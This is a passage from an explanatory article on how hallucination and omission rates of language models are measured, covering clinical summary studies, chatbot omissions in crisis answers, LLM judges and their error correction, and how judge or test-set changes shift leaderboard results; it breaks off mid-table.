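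Dividing by all the sentences in the transcript also lowers the omission rate. The transcript contains greetings, repetition and small talk that no doctor would write down, and the reviewers counted a missing sentence as an omission only if it was clinically relevant. If half of the transcript sentences were relevant, the model would have omitted about 7% of the relevant ones.

*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, gives published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. Part of that range comes from whether a study counts sentences or whole documents. The 191 hallucinated sentences behind the 1.47% figure came from a set of 450 notes, so as many as 42% of the notes could have contained one, the same as the share of GPT-4 summaries with a hallucination in the emergency study. The 1.47% also doesn't describe any single system, because it combines 18 experiments,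 including one in which clinicians wrote the notes and another that began with a deliberately flawed note.

The hallucination rate also depends on how a study separates hallucinations from other errors. Taylor and colleagues separately counted "accidental inclusions", meaning real information from the visit that the scribe wrongly included or attributed to the wrong person. In one case, the scribe listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. Accidental inclusions occurred in 9.3% of notes. In many tests, they would count as hallucinations. That could raise the pilot's hallucination rate to as much as 20.8%, depending on how many notes had both errors, and could make hallucinations more common than omissions.

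Draper and colleagues' figures are shares of all errors, so they don't show how often a note contained a hallucination. A scribe could lower its hallucination share just by omitting more. The researchers also report each product's median counts per consultation, which ranged from 1 to 6 for omissions and from 0 to 1 for hallucinations.

### Which errors do more harm

Three of the studies report how many errors of each type were serious, but they define "serious" differently. Taylor and colleagues count errors rated 4 or 5 on a harm scale from 0 to 5. Draper and colleagues count errors that four doctors gave an average rating of at least 4 out of 5. Asgari and colleagues count errors that could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected.

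| Study | Hallucinations that were serious | Omissions that were serious | More serious errors in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues | 22% | 11% | Hallucinations, 9 to 7 |
| Draper and colleagues | 19% | 5% | Omissions, with 60% of all serious errors |
| Asgari and colleagues | 44% | 17% | Omissions, 286 to 84 |

A hallucination was at least twice as likely as an omission to be serious, but in two of the three studies omissions were so common that they made up most of the serious errors. A hospital that tracked only fabrications would have missed those errors.

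Taylor and colleagues also report that 5.3% of notes (19 of the 356) contained an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. This figure covers every type of error in the pilot, not only hallucinations. The 19 notes contained nine serious hallucinations, seven serious omissions, five serious accidental inclusions and two serious cases of bias. Serious hallucinations alone occurred in 2.5% of notes.

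In the emergency study, by contrast, GPT-4's omissions were more harmful on average than its hallucinations, scoring 0.67 and 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 7. Many of the hallucinations occurred because the hospital had removed identifying details from the records. In 15 of the 48 hallucinations that reviewers categorized, GPT-4 had filled in a redacted passage. One of these was the most dangerous error in the study, in which GPT-4 attributed a patient's vertigo to a likely stroke when the actual diagnosis was migraine. The next two worst errors were omissions of a stroke alert and an eye pressure measurement.

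Draper and colleagues propose scoring both types of error on one scale, weighted by severity. Their exponential Impact Score gives an error of severity w a weight of eʷ − e, where e is about 2.718. An error of severity 5, which could be fatal, counts as much as 31 errors of severity 2, which are negligible. On their simpler linear scale, it counts as much as 2.5 of them. Either scale lets a dangerous omission outweigh a trivial fabrication, which F1 can't do, but the result depends heavily on the tester's choice of scale.

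### Whether omissions reverse the ranking

Ranking by omissions sometimes reverses the ranking by fabrications, but none of these studies shows this for commercial products. Draper and colleagues compared seven commercial scribes, but the ranges they report don't show whether the scribes with the fewest omissions had the most hallucinations. The other comparisons involve models, prompts or human writers.

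| Comparison | Hallucinations or accuracy | Omissions or thoroughness | Same order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, emergency summaries | 42% and 64% | 47% and 50% | Yes |
| Several AI agents and a single model, stroke treatment | 20.6% and 33.6% | 24.5% and 38.5% | Yes |
| Two GPT-4 prompts, major errors in 25 notes | 1 and 2 | 10 and 0 | No |
| AI scribe and clinicians, scores out of 5 | 4.67 and 4.83 for accuracy | 4.56 and 3.94 for thoroughness | No |

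The stroke figures come from *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, which tested whether a group of cooperating agents gives safer advice than one model. The agents did better on both measures. GPT-4 also did better than GPT-3.5 Turbo on both, although the three-point gap in omissions could easily be chance in a sample of 100 visits.

The third row compares Asgari and colleagues' two best experiments. The first prompt produced one major hallucination and ten major omissions, and the second produced two major hallucinations and no major omissions. One extra hallucination in 25 notes is too small a difference to rank the prompts, so the reversal in ranking is weak, but the gap in omissions is large. Someone who compared only hallucinations could easily pick the prompt with ten major omissions.

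The scores in the last row come from 18 pairs of notes in *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, a trial in an outpatient clinic. The scribe's notes were more thorough than the clinicians' but slightly less accurate. Asgari and colleagues found the opposite with GPT-4, which hallucinated slightly less than clinicians but omitted more. Both comparisons are small, but neither suggests that hallucination and omission rates are interchangeable.

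Hallucinations and omissions don't always trade off. When Asgari and colleagues had GPT-4 extract a list of facts before writing the note, major hallucinations rose from 4 to 25 and major omissions from 24 to 47. GPT-4's emergency summaries were much shorter than GPT-3.5 Turbo's, with a median of 235 words against 370, but had no more omissions. Draper and colleagues found no significant relationship between a note's length and its number of errors. A system can lower its fabrication rate by saying less, but length alone is a poor guide to whether it has done so.

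### Omissions as a safety outcome

The case for measuring omissions is strongest where leaving out information can be dangerous. In *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions*, Ni, Qadir and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta, on 2,075 mental health questions that they generated by combining different users, topics, situations and tones. Three people labeled each answer, and senior experts settled disagreements. An answer had an omission if it left out guidance that the situation called for, such as a crisis line for someone considering self-harm, even if the user hadn't asked for it.

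Overall, 6.5% of answers contained a hallucination and 13.2% an omission. The rates for individual topics differed much more:

| Topic | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Medication | 10.9% | 13.2% |
| Depression | 7.5% | 18.7% |
| Crisis and suicidality | 4.3% | 36.2% |
| Other medical conditions | 2.6% | 3.7% |

Crisis and suicidality ranked seventh of the ten topics by hallucination rate, so a developer who looked only at that rate would have thought it relatively safe. But it had the worst omission rate by a wide margin. Ni and colleagues call omission a silent failure, because an answer can be warm and coherent without telling a person in danger where to get help. They want developers to treat omission, like hallucination, as a primary safety outcome. The gap in the crisis answers is too large to dismiss, though the exact rates may not carry over to real conversations because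 the study covers one model and artificial questions.

In *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions*, an overlapping team (Hussain, Malin and colleagues, 2026) studied a different collection of chatbot answers. They found hallucinations in 87 of 4,418 answers (2.0%) and omissions in 124 of 3,368 (3.7%). Omissions were again about twice as common, but both rates were less than a third of those in the other study. Stricter labeling may partly explain the lower rates, since three people from different groups, such as clinicians and patients, all had to agree unless a senior expert stepped in. The two rates come from separate sets of answers, so they don't show how many answers had neither error.

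### A composite rate for news answers

Some studies combine omissions, fabrications and other faults into one headline number. In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. For the study, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. They found at least one "significant issue" in 45% of the answers.

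| Type of significant issue | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Sourcing, such as missing or misleading attribution | 31% |
| Accuracy | 20% |
| Insufficient context | 14% |
| Any significant issue | 45% |

The first three rows add up to more than 45% because an answer could have several issues. Of these issues, missing context is closest to an omission, and accuracy is closest to a hallucination. Only 20% of answers had a significant accuracy problem, so at least 25% had another significant issue but no significant inaccuracy. Quoting 45% as the share of news answers that are hallucinated therefore more than doubles the share with significant accuracy problems.

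The composite also affects comparisons between assistants. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, more than twice the rate of any other assistant, largely because 72% of its answers had significant sourcing problems. Those problems are a serious fault in a news product, but they don't show that Gemini made up twice as much news as the other assistants.

### Who decides what was required

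The main objection to an omission rate is that omissions have no natural limit. A checker looking for fabrications can stop after checking every claim in the answer. But every summary leaves out most of its source, and a reviewer can always think of something else it might have included, so the omission rate depends on the reviewer as much as on the model.

The clinical studies are open to this objection. Taylor and colleagues asked each physician whether the draft left out anything the physician would have included, so a physician who writes long notes would report more omissions than one who writes short notes. Physicians could also miss an omission if they had forgotten the detail themselves. In the emergency study, two reviewers initially agreed on 91.9% of judgments about omissions, compared with 93.6% for hallucinations and 95.8% for inaccuracies. This small difference suggests that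 trained reviewers with the same instructions can judge omissions nearly as consistently as hallucinations.

A tester can go further and fix the list of required items before seeing any output. In *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation*, Singh, Kaur and colleagues (2026) did this for newborns leaving intensive care. Clinicians defined 72 fields, such as the duration of antibiotics and the start of feeding. A missing field counted as an omission only if the patient's record contained the information. Reviewers therefore can't add fields after reading the summary, and a model isn't penalized for leaving out something that nobody recorded.

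When there is no standard form, the list of what an answer should include can come from the request. Hao and colleagues have a language model break each request into conditions and sort them into mandatory, important and optional. An answer's score is the weight of the conditions it meets divided by the total weight of all conditions, multiplied by 10. This works for "name three Spanish explorers", but it can miss things a user needs and doesn't ask for, such as a phone number for a person in crisis. Ni and colleagues therefore recommend checklists that clinicians help to write.

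A fixed checklist can still produce a misleading comparison. On the 401 admissions that Singh and colleagues evaluated, the AI summaries scored 0.91 for completeness and the clinicians' summaries scored 0.67. But the developers had revised the AI system's prompts over 15 rounds, based on the omissions that the checklist revealed, while the clinicians had written their summaries during normal work. The model that wrote the AI summaries, GPT-4o mini, also scored both sets. The result shows that developers can tune a system to a known checklist, but it is weak evidence that the AI summaries would be more complete by another hospital's standard.

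A checklist can also encourage fabrication if a model has to fill in every field. For example, the prompt for the heart-attack transfer calls required a time that callers hadn't always given. The system for newborns could instead write "Not documented during admission" for missing information. A test should accept that answer if the record lacks the information, and count it as an omission otherwise.

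People will disagree about what belongs on the list, but they can debate it publicly in advance and then apply the same list to every product. For the hospital summaries in the first example, the obvious people to ask are the family doctors who will receive them. They could make the penicillin allergy mandatory, so that any summary without it fails however accurate the rest is, and give the appointment date a lower weight. Publishing the checklist and the omission rate beside the fabrication rate would let a hospital with different priorities apply its own weights.

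## Choosing and checking the judge

A checklist helps only if a person or model reads the summary and notices that, for example, a penicillin allergy is missing. Doctors did this checking in most of the hospital studies. On public leaderboards, another AI model usually does it, and its mistakes affect the published rate.

### People, classifiers and general models

People are the usual standard for testing automatic judges, but they are slow, expensive and inconsistent. Even a person who knows the subject perfectly can make mistakes. In *MonperrusBench* (2026), the software researcher Martin Monperrus asked 29 language models for his biography and checked the answers against his own life. The number of false statements attributed to GPT-4 is eight in one passage of the paper but seven in its table of results.

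A trained classifier is much cheaper. Vectara's HHEM reads an article and a summary and scores their consistency from 0 to 1. Anything under 0.5 counts as hallucinated. This cut-off is also a choice. A summary that scores 0.55 passes, but would fail if the cut-off were 0.6. According to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, the 2025 paper that introduced FaithJudge, the open version of HHEM has only 110 million parameters, and Vectara has used it to score more than 130 models.

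The third option is a general language model with written instructions. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared six sets of automatic hallucination measures on the output of 37 models. The measures often didn't match human judgments, and GPT-4 as a judge did best overall.

### How instructions become the definition

A general model used as a judge follows its grading instructions, even where they differ from the test's description. Artificial Analysis publishes the instructions for AA-Briefcase, a test in which models write business reports from a large set of files. The judge sees the report but not the files it cites. It assesses whether citations are "present, specific, and well-formed", so an invented citation in the right format can pass. This rule is reasonable because AA-Briefcase isn't meant to measure hallucination. In Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, a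 test of legal work that Artificial Analysis also runs, the grading includes a check against the source documents, and a material hallucination reduces the score for the task to zero. Both tests use a panel of three AI judges, so that detail alone doesn't show which test would catch an invented citation.

Instructions also determine how strict a judge is. A poster for *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* shows a news story about an explosion at a Chinese plant that makes paraxylene, which the story describes as "reportedly carcinogenic". Grok-3's summary dropped "reportedly" and changed "no reports" of casualties in an earlier explosion to no casualties. FaithJudge failed the summary for these changes and one other. Many readers would accept them, although the researchers point out that there is only weak evidence that paraxylene causes cancer.

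HHEM has no written instructions. Its definition of hallucination comes from the labels in its training data, and Vectara keeps most of the training details confidential, so an outsider can find out what HHEM counts as a hallucination only by testing it.

Another approach is to give the judge a list of known errors. Monperrus combined the false statements from all the biographies into one list and asked five models which of them each biography contained. GPT-4o mini had an F1 of 0.29, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, with 0.93. GPT-5.2 found the same share of the errors as Gemini, 87.5%, but more than a third of the matches it reported were wrong, compared with about 1% of Gemini's. This task is much easier than ordinary judging, because the judge only has to match text to a list. If a model invented a new award for Monperrus, the judge would miss it, since the award would not be on the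 list.

### How often judges agree with people

The FaithJudge team tested existing judges on four sets of summaries that people had already labeled: summaries from older summarization systems, summaries from RAGTruth, summaries of meetings, and summaries from FaithBench, which uses deliberately difficult passages. The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hallucinated summaries that a judge flags and the share of sound summaries that it passes. A judge that guesses at random scores 50%.

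The language models judged whole summaries under two sets of instructions, one from Google's FACTS Grounding test and one by Luo and colleagues that has the judge reason step by step. In a separate run, a model split each summary into claims and the judge checked the claims.

| Judge | What it judged | Average of four datasets | FaithBench only |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1 | Whole summary | 65.8% | 52.6% |
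| HHEM-2.1 | Claims | 67.1% | 66.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Whole summary, FACTS instructions | 67.4% | 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Whole summary, Luo instructions | 75.3% | 58.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Claims | 70.8% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4o | Whole summary, FACTS instructions | 76.6% | 65.9% |
| GPT-4o | Whole summary, Luo instructions | 77.4% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | Claims | 73.0% | 65.3% |
| o3-mini | Whole summary, FACTS instructions | 75.0% | 68.8% |
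| o3-mini | Whole summary, Luo instructions | 76.2% | 63.3% |
| o3-mini | Claims | 72.1% | 67.4% |

Changing the instructions improved Qwen's average by 8 points but GPT-4o's by less than one. On the meeting summaries, Qwen rose from 69% to 83%. The same judge can therefore be mediocre or good depending on its prompt, which most leaderboards don't print beside their results.

In the study, all seven trained classifiers did better on FaithBench when they judged individual claims instead of whole summaries, but only four did better on average. GPT-4o and o3-mini did better on average with whole summaries, though that comparison is less clean because their instructions also differed between the two settings.

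HHEM's 52.6% is close to guessing, but it probably understates how well HHEM works elsewhere. FaithBench chose its passages using detectors that included HHEM and GPT-4o with the Luo instructions.

FaithJudge gives the judge up to nine other summaries of the same article, in which people have marked and labeled the hallucinations. With these examples, o3-mini's balanced accuracy on FaithBench rose from 68.8% to 84.0%, and GPT-4o's from 65.9% to 79.5%. Llama 3.1 8B didn't improve. Adding examples made the judge flag more of the real hallucinations, but also raised false alarms slightly.

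The gain depends on people labeling several summaries of every article in the test. That is practical for a leaderboard that reuses the same articles for years, but it wouldn't help a company checking summaries of new documents every day.

The next table compares FaithJudge's verdicts, with o3-mini as the judge, with the human labels on all 750 FaithBench summaries.

| Human label | Flagged | Passed | Share flagged |
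|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 322 | 74 | 81% |
| Questionable | 38 | 29 | 57% |
| Benign | 34 | 50 | 40% |
| Consistent | 27 | 176 | 13% |

The 84.0% covers only the first and last rows. On benign cases, where a summary adds something true that the article doesn't contain, FaithJudge's verdicts are close to a 50/50 split. When the researchers added "benign" as a possible answer, FaithJudge gave it to only 10 of the 84 benign summaries.

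FaithJudge agreed with people more closely on the total than on individual summaries. It flagged 421 summaries, or 56%, while people found unwanted hallucinations in 396, or 53%. The totals are close partly by luck, because FaithJudge missed 74 summaries with unwanted hallucinations but more than offset them by flagging 99 in which people found none.

People make mistakes as well, and the researchers report finding some wrong labels in FaithBench. Some of FaithJudge's apparent errors may therefore be correct.

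### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

A judge misses some hallucinations and flags some sound outputs, so the rate it reports depends on both kinds of error:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

FaithJudge's sensitivity is 322 of 396, or about 81%, if only unwanted hallucinations count. Its false-positive rate is 27 of 203, or about 13%. If a model hallucinates in 2% of its summaries, the judge correctly flags 1.6% of all summaries and wrongly flags 13%, for a total of about 15%.

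| True rate | Observed rate | Share of flags that are real hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13% | 0% |
| 2% | 15% | 11% |
| 10% | 20% | 40% |
| 30% | 34% | 72% |
| 66% | 58% | 92% |

A model that hallucinates 10% of the time appears only about a third worse than one that hallucinates 2% of the time. At a true rate of 2%, eight out of nine flags are false alarms. The judge reports too many hallucinations until the true rate reaches about 42%, and too few above that. The last row is the mix in FaithBench without the questionable and benign summaries, which helps explain why the researchers describe FaithJudge as tending to underreport.

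Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Correcting an observed rate of 20% gives (20 − 13.3) ÷ (81.3 − 13.3), or about 10%. The accuracy of this correction depends on the accuracy of the error rates used. With 203 sound summaries, the margin of error on the false-positive rate is nearly 5 percentage points. The corrected rate would be 16% if the true false-positive rate were 8.6%, and 3% if it were 18%.

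FaithJudge's own leaderboard shows that the correction can fail when the error rates come from different material. It gave Gemini 2.5 Pro an overall rate of 7.6% across FaithBench and three tasks from RAGTruth. Applying the correction to that figure gives a true rate of −8%, which is impossible. On one of the tasks, answering questions from supplied passages, FaithJudge flagged only 1 of the model's 139 answers. A false-positive rate of 13% would have produced about 18 flags even if every answer had been sound. The judge must therefore make far fewer false alarms on those answers than on FaithBench. The 13% figure comes from deliberately hard cases, so subtracting it from a rate measured on ordinary ones is not valid.

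A judge multiplies the difference between two models' true rates by the denominator of the fraction, which equals twice the judge's balanced accuracy minus 1. A judge with a balanced accuracy of 84% therefore shrinks a 10-point difference to 6.8 points. HHEM, with a balanced accuracy of 52.6% on whole FaithBench summaries, would shrink it to half a point, which a sample of ordinary size could not detect.

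A judge that made errors equally often on every model would narrow the gaps between models but keep their order. In practice, chance and uneven errors both change the order. The FaithJudge paper compared rankings of ten models with a ranking based on all the human labels. Of the 45 pairs of models, FaithJudge reversed 6 and Vectara's HHEM leaderboard reversed 16. A random ranking would reverse 22 or 23 on average. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to HHEM, because its leaderboard covers many articles that are not in FaithBench.

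### Verdicts that are neither pass nor fail

Some judges return a third verdict when they can't decide, and the test's designer has to choose how to score it. *The Scoring Problem in Multi-Model LLM Benchmarks*, a 2026 preprint, examines this problem on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Five models each answered 790 questions, giving 3,950 responses. The hallucination rate ranged from 8.9% to 31.3% depending on how the scoring handled abstentions, refusals on policy grounds and responses the judge found ambiguous.

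The range seems to depend entirely on whether ambiguous responses count as hallucinations. The first judge called 22.4% of the responses ambiguous, and adding these to the low rate of 8.9% gives the high rate of 31.3%.

To find out which was closer to the truth, three people reviewed 100 of the ambiguous responses and decided that 77% were hallucinations the judge had missed. Adding 77% of the ambiguous responses to the low rate gives 26.1%, which the preprint calls the ground truth. That term is too strong, because the sample of 100 has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the same calculation could give anything from 24% to 28%. It also assumes that the judge was right about every response it found clear. Still, the result is good evidence against counting ambiguous responses as sound, since doing so would have caught only about a third of the hallucinations.

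The rule also affects models unequally. The judge labeled 34% of Llama 70B's responses ambiguous but only 12.5% of Claude Sonnet's, so a rule that ignores ambiguous responses benefits Llama much more. A second judge, a Claude model, labeled only 13.7% of all responses ambiguous. Across the two judges and three scoring rules, GPT-4o's rate ranged from 7.2% to 27.8% and Llama's from 9.8% to 43.8%. The ranking changed five times across the six combinations.

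The preprint recommends publishing the rate under all three rules and using two judges, with people settling the unclear cases. Publishing all three rates takes almost no extra work once the verdicts exist. Human review takes more, but in this case a sample of 100 narrowed a 22-point range to about 4 points.

### When a leaderboard changes its judge

At first, a real change of judge seems to have mattered much less. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the judges for three of its tests, including AA-Omniscience, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. It described the effect as small. Most models' scores on its Intelligence Index moved by less than a point, and the largest increase was 2.7 points.

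However, a change in hallucination rates would barely have affected the index. At the time, 100% minus the hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience made up only 4% of the index, so a model's hallucination rate would have had to change by 25 percentage points to move the index by one point.

Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July, gives some idea of how much the rates changed. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported a hallucination rate of 50% at launch, under the old judge. An Artificial Analysis board that appears to date from after the change gives the model an accuracy of 61% and a score of 37. It therefore got 24% of the questions wrong (61 − 37), out of the 39% it did not answer correctly, which makes its hallucination rate about 62%. Because the published figures are rounded, the rate could be anywhere from 58% to 65%, so it rose by at least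 7 points and probably by about 12.

Over the same period, Opus 5's overall index rose slightly. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) put it at 61 in July, and the August announcement put it at 63.

The new judge is the most likely cause of the higher hallucination rate, since the questions did not change until October, but results from one model are weak evidence. Artificial Analysis tested Opus 5 before its release and may have run the questions again later. A different reasoning setting is a less likely explanation, because the next lower setting also gives a rate of about 62%.

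A small disagreement between the judges could explain the change. If Opus 5's accuracy was 61% under both, its share of wrong answers rose from 19.5% to 24% of all questions. The new judge would only have had to move about one in 22 of all answers from "partial" or "not attempted" to "incorrect." The hallucination rate counts only the questions that Opus 5 did not get right, which are 39% of the total, so those 4.5 points become nearly 12.

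This makes the boundaries between "incorrect", "partial" and "not attempted" the most important thing to check in a judge for AA-Omniscience. Artificial Analysis says it chose GPT-5.6 Luna for its strong agreement with people on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and on a test of reasoning over long documents. Both tests sort answers into right and wrong, so agreement there doesn't show that Luna would agree with people about which answers are partial or not attempted.

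GPT-5.6 Luna is also at least the third judge for AA-Omniscience in under a year. Artificial Analysis replaced an earlier one, Gemini 2.5 Flash, because Google had withdrawn it. Artificial Analysis updates all the scores on its site when it changes judges, so the current scores are comparable with each other but not with rates quoted in old news stories. Nobody can reproduce an old rate exactly if its judge is no longer available.

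Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found that GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate on OpenAI's internal benchmark fell from 4.2% to 2% within hours of the model's announcement and was back at 4.2% the next day. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI attributed such changes in general to noise and fixes, but did not say what caused these. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, which works on AI evaluation, told Forlini that scores often shift before a launch because settings, including the grading setup, are still changing. Chen added that a judge can give different verdicts on the same answer.

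The sizes of the changes are weak evidence about their cause. Astra's rate fell by 2.2 points and Sol's by 2.8. Under the correction formula, a judge that produced fewer false alarms would lower both rates by similar amounts, whereas one that missed more hallucinations would lower the higher rate by much more. Fewer false alarms would fit the figures fairly well, but so would removing some faulty questions that both models had failed. Whatever the cause, Astra's rate changed by half, and a reader who saw only one version of the page could not have known about the change.

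### Self-preference and panels

A judge may be more lenient toward its own answers or those of models from the same company. The FaithJudge team looked for this by having three models judge one another and themselves. Each model wrote 511 responses, and the rates here are calculated from the number that each judge flagged.

| Model under test | Judged by o3-mini | Judged by Gemini 2.0 Flash | Judged by Llama 4 Maverick |
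|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10.2% | 6.1% | 13.9% |
| o3-mini | 12.5% | 5.7% | 18.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 20.5% | 14.1% | 21.5% |

None of the three models ranked itself higher than the other judges did. Gemini put o3-mini slightly ahead of itself, and Llama put itself last. But rank alone can miss favoritism. Compared with o3-mini as judge, Llama, the strictest judge, flagged 30 more of o3-mini's responses and 19 more of Gemini's, but only 5 more of its own. Llama may have been lenient toward itself, or o3-mini may have already flagged most of Llama's errors, leaving fewer for a stricter judge to add, and three models are too few to tell which.

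The judges differ much more clearly in overall strictness. o3-mini's rate was 5.7% with Gemini as the judge and 18.4% with Llama, even though the responses and the labeled examples were the same. A vendor that chose its judge after seeing these results could cut its published rate by about two thirds.

A panel of judges is the usual remedy. The original FACTS Grounding test combined GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro so that no single company's model decided the result. Panels could also reduce ordinary mistakes. If three judges each had FaithJudge's error rates and made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would raise balanced accuracy from 84% to 93%, with sensitivity rising from 81% to 91% and the false-positive rate falling from 13% to 5%.

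Real panels improve far less than that. The FaithJudge team measured the balanced accuracy of the same three judges and of their majority vote. The FaithBench scores are lower here because questionable and benign summaries count as hallucinated.

| Material | Best single judge | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, RAGTruth | 84.9% | 88.0% |
| Summaries, FaithBench | 77.6% | 79.1% |
| Descriptions of businesses from data, RAGTruth | 85.1% | 85.8% |
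| Answers to questions, RAGTruth | 85.4% | 83.8% |

The most likely reason is that the judges tend to make the same mistakes, perhaps because the same cases are hard for all of them. Weaker judges can also outvote a stronger one. In a separate test on FaithBench, o3-mini alone reached 84.0%, but a panel of o3-mini and three weaker judges reached 80.2%. The researchers chose a single judge, partly to save money.

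The word "panel" can also mean different procedures. In its test of reasoning over medical records, Artificial Analysis takes a majority vote of three judges. In AA-Briefcase, one member of the panel decides each check, and it does so for every model. This spreads any favoritism across three companies' models, but no second judge can correct a mistake. AA-Omniscience has no panel, and an OpenAI model grades every model, including OpenAI's own. Self-preference probably matters less there because the judge compares a short answer with a reference answer, but it could still affect the grading of borderline partial answers.

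### Checking a judge on the material at hand

A judge's error rates change with the material, so a company that relies on one needs to measure them on its own outputs. It can have people label a random sample without seeing the judge's verdicts, then calculate the sensitivity and the false-positive rate. When hallucinations are rare, however, the estimate of sensitivity is imprecise because the sample contains so few of them. At a true rate of 2%, a sample of 1,000 outputs contains about 20 hallucinations, and a sensitivity of 81% measured on 20 cases has a margin of error of about 17 points.

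If the aim is only to estimate the true rate, it is more efficient to sample the flagged and passed outputs separately:

true rate = share flagged × share of flags that are real + share passed × share of passes that are hallucinated

Suppose a judge flags 15% of a company's summaries, and reviewers then check 400 of them. They find real hallucinations in 22 of 200 flagged summaries (11%) and in one of 200 that passed (0.5%). The estimated true rate is 15% × 11% + 85% × 0.5%, or about 2.1%, compared with the 15% the judge flagged.

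Companies should check the sample of passed summaries even though almost all of them are good, because reviewing only the flagged outputs reveals the judge's false alarms but not its misses. Each hallucination found in the sample adds more than 0.4 points to the estimated rate, so finding four instead of one would raise it from 2.1% to 3.4%. Companies should repeat the check whenever the judge, its instructions or the kind of document changes.

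## Choosing the questions and the test conditions

A model's hallucination rate can change a great deal even if the definition and the judge stay the same. Harder questions, longer documents, a search tool or an extra sentence in the prompt can each raise or lower it. Test makers often change several of these at once, which makes it hard to tell how much each one contributed.

### Longer texts on Vectara's leaderboard

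In November 2025, Vectara replaced the roughly 1,000 short texts behind its leaderboard with more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). GPT-5's hallucination rate rose from 1.4% to 15.1%, while DeepSeek-R1's fell from 14.3% to 11.3%. R1 therefore went from having ten times GPT-5's rate to having a lower rate than GPT-5. Chance is unlikely to explain either change, because the margin of error was about 2.2 points for R1's old rate and under a point for the other three rates.

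Vectara expected higher rates because the new texts are longer and harder, and its breakdown supports this. Rates generally rise with article length, and they are higher for complex texts, such as a manual on a computer chip's boot settings, than for simple ones, such as a news article about panic attacks. The set contains 3,792 simple articles and 3,939 complex ones, and the overall rate depends on that mix. A model that hallucinated on 5% of simple articles and 15% of complex ones would have a rate of about 10% on the leaderboard, but only 6% at a company where nine in ten documents are simple.

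Article length may affect the hallucination rate partly because the rate is counted per summary. Vectara's classifier, HHEM, gives each summary a single score, and the prompt allows a summary to be up to 20% as long as the article. Longer articles can therefore produce longer summaries, which have more chances for an error. If errors were independent, making summaries about 12 times as long would raise a rate from 1.4% to 15.1%, even if the share of wrong claims stayed the same. Vectara also measures average summary length, so readers can check how much of the rise this could explain.

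The length and difficulty of the new texts don't explain why R1's rate fell. The prompt also changed, though Vectara describes the difference as slight. The new version tells the model to use only the passage, not to infer anything, and to keep the passage's tone. A stricter rule against inference could help a model that tends to add background. The prompt also gives the model a sentence to use when it can't summarize a text. Refusals don't count toward the rate, so a model that declined difficult articles would look better. The judge may also have changed, since Vectara's announcement doesn't give the version of HHEM used for either set of results. GPT-5's increase is large enough that the new texts probably account for most of it, but R1's decrease could come from any of these changes.

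Vectara limits the effect of refusals by including in its chart of the 25 best models only those that summarized at least 95% of the articles. Refusals can still lower a model's measured rate. The best rate at the launch was 3.3%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. A model with that rate that declined 5% of the articles could have had a rate as high as 8.1% if it had summarized every article.

### New questions in AA-Omniscience

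Version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. Artificial Analysis removed "saturated" questions, which models could already answer, and the 600 questions it had made public. It also added new questions and revised ambiguous or faulty ones. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that Net Scores fell by 2 points on average, with a median drop of 0.6, so some models must have dropped much further than the typical one. Artificial Analysis attributes the lower scores to the removal of saturated questions, not to any decline in the models.

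That explanation works for the Net Score but not for the hallucination rate. In the earlier example, a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right, gets 150 wrong and declines 150. Suppose the tester removes 400 of the questions the model answered correctly.

| Measure | All 1,000 questions | Remaining 600 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Net Score | 55 | 25 |
| Wrong, of all questions | 15% | 25% |
| Wrong, of attempted questions | 18% | 33% |
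| AA-Omniscience's published rate | 50% | 50% |

Removing questions the model got right has no effect on the published rate, which never included them. Any change in the rate must come from the new and revised questions, or from removing questions the model missed.

The board compares Net Scores on the two versions but not hallucination rates. Claude Fable 5.1's hallucination rate works out at about 73% on the old questions and 69% on the new ones. Fable did slightly better on the new questions, although most models did worse. But because of rounding, the old rate could be from 69% to 77% and the new one from 65% to 73%. The new rate is also based on only about 960 questions, which gives it a margin of error of about 3 points. These figures are too imprecise to show that Fable's rate changed.

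Faulty questions distort the hallucination rate most for models that make few mistakes. Suppose 1% of the current questions still had a wrong reference answer, and that Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable had answered all of them correctly. Fixing the questions would lower Carbon's hallucination rate by about a fifth, from 11% to about 9%, but Fable's only from 69% to about 68%.

The mix of subjects can also reverse which model scores higher. Suppose a test has 500 questions on law and 500 on software. Models X and Y each answer 600 correctly, but X does better on law and Y does better on software.

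| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
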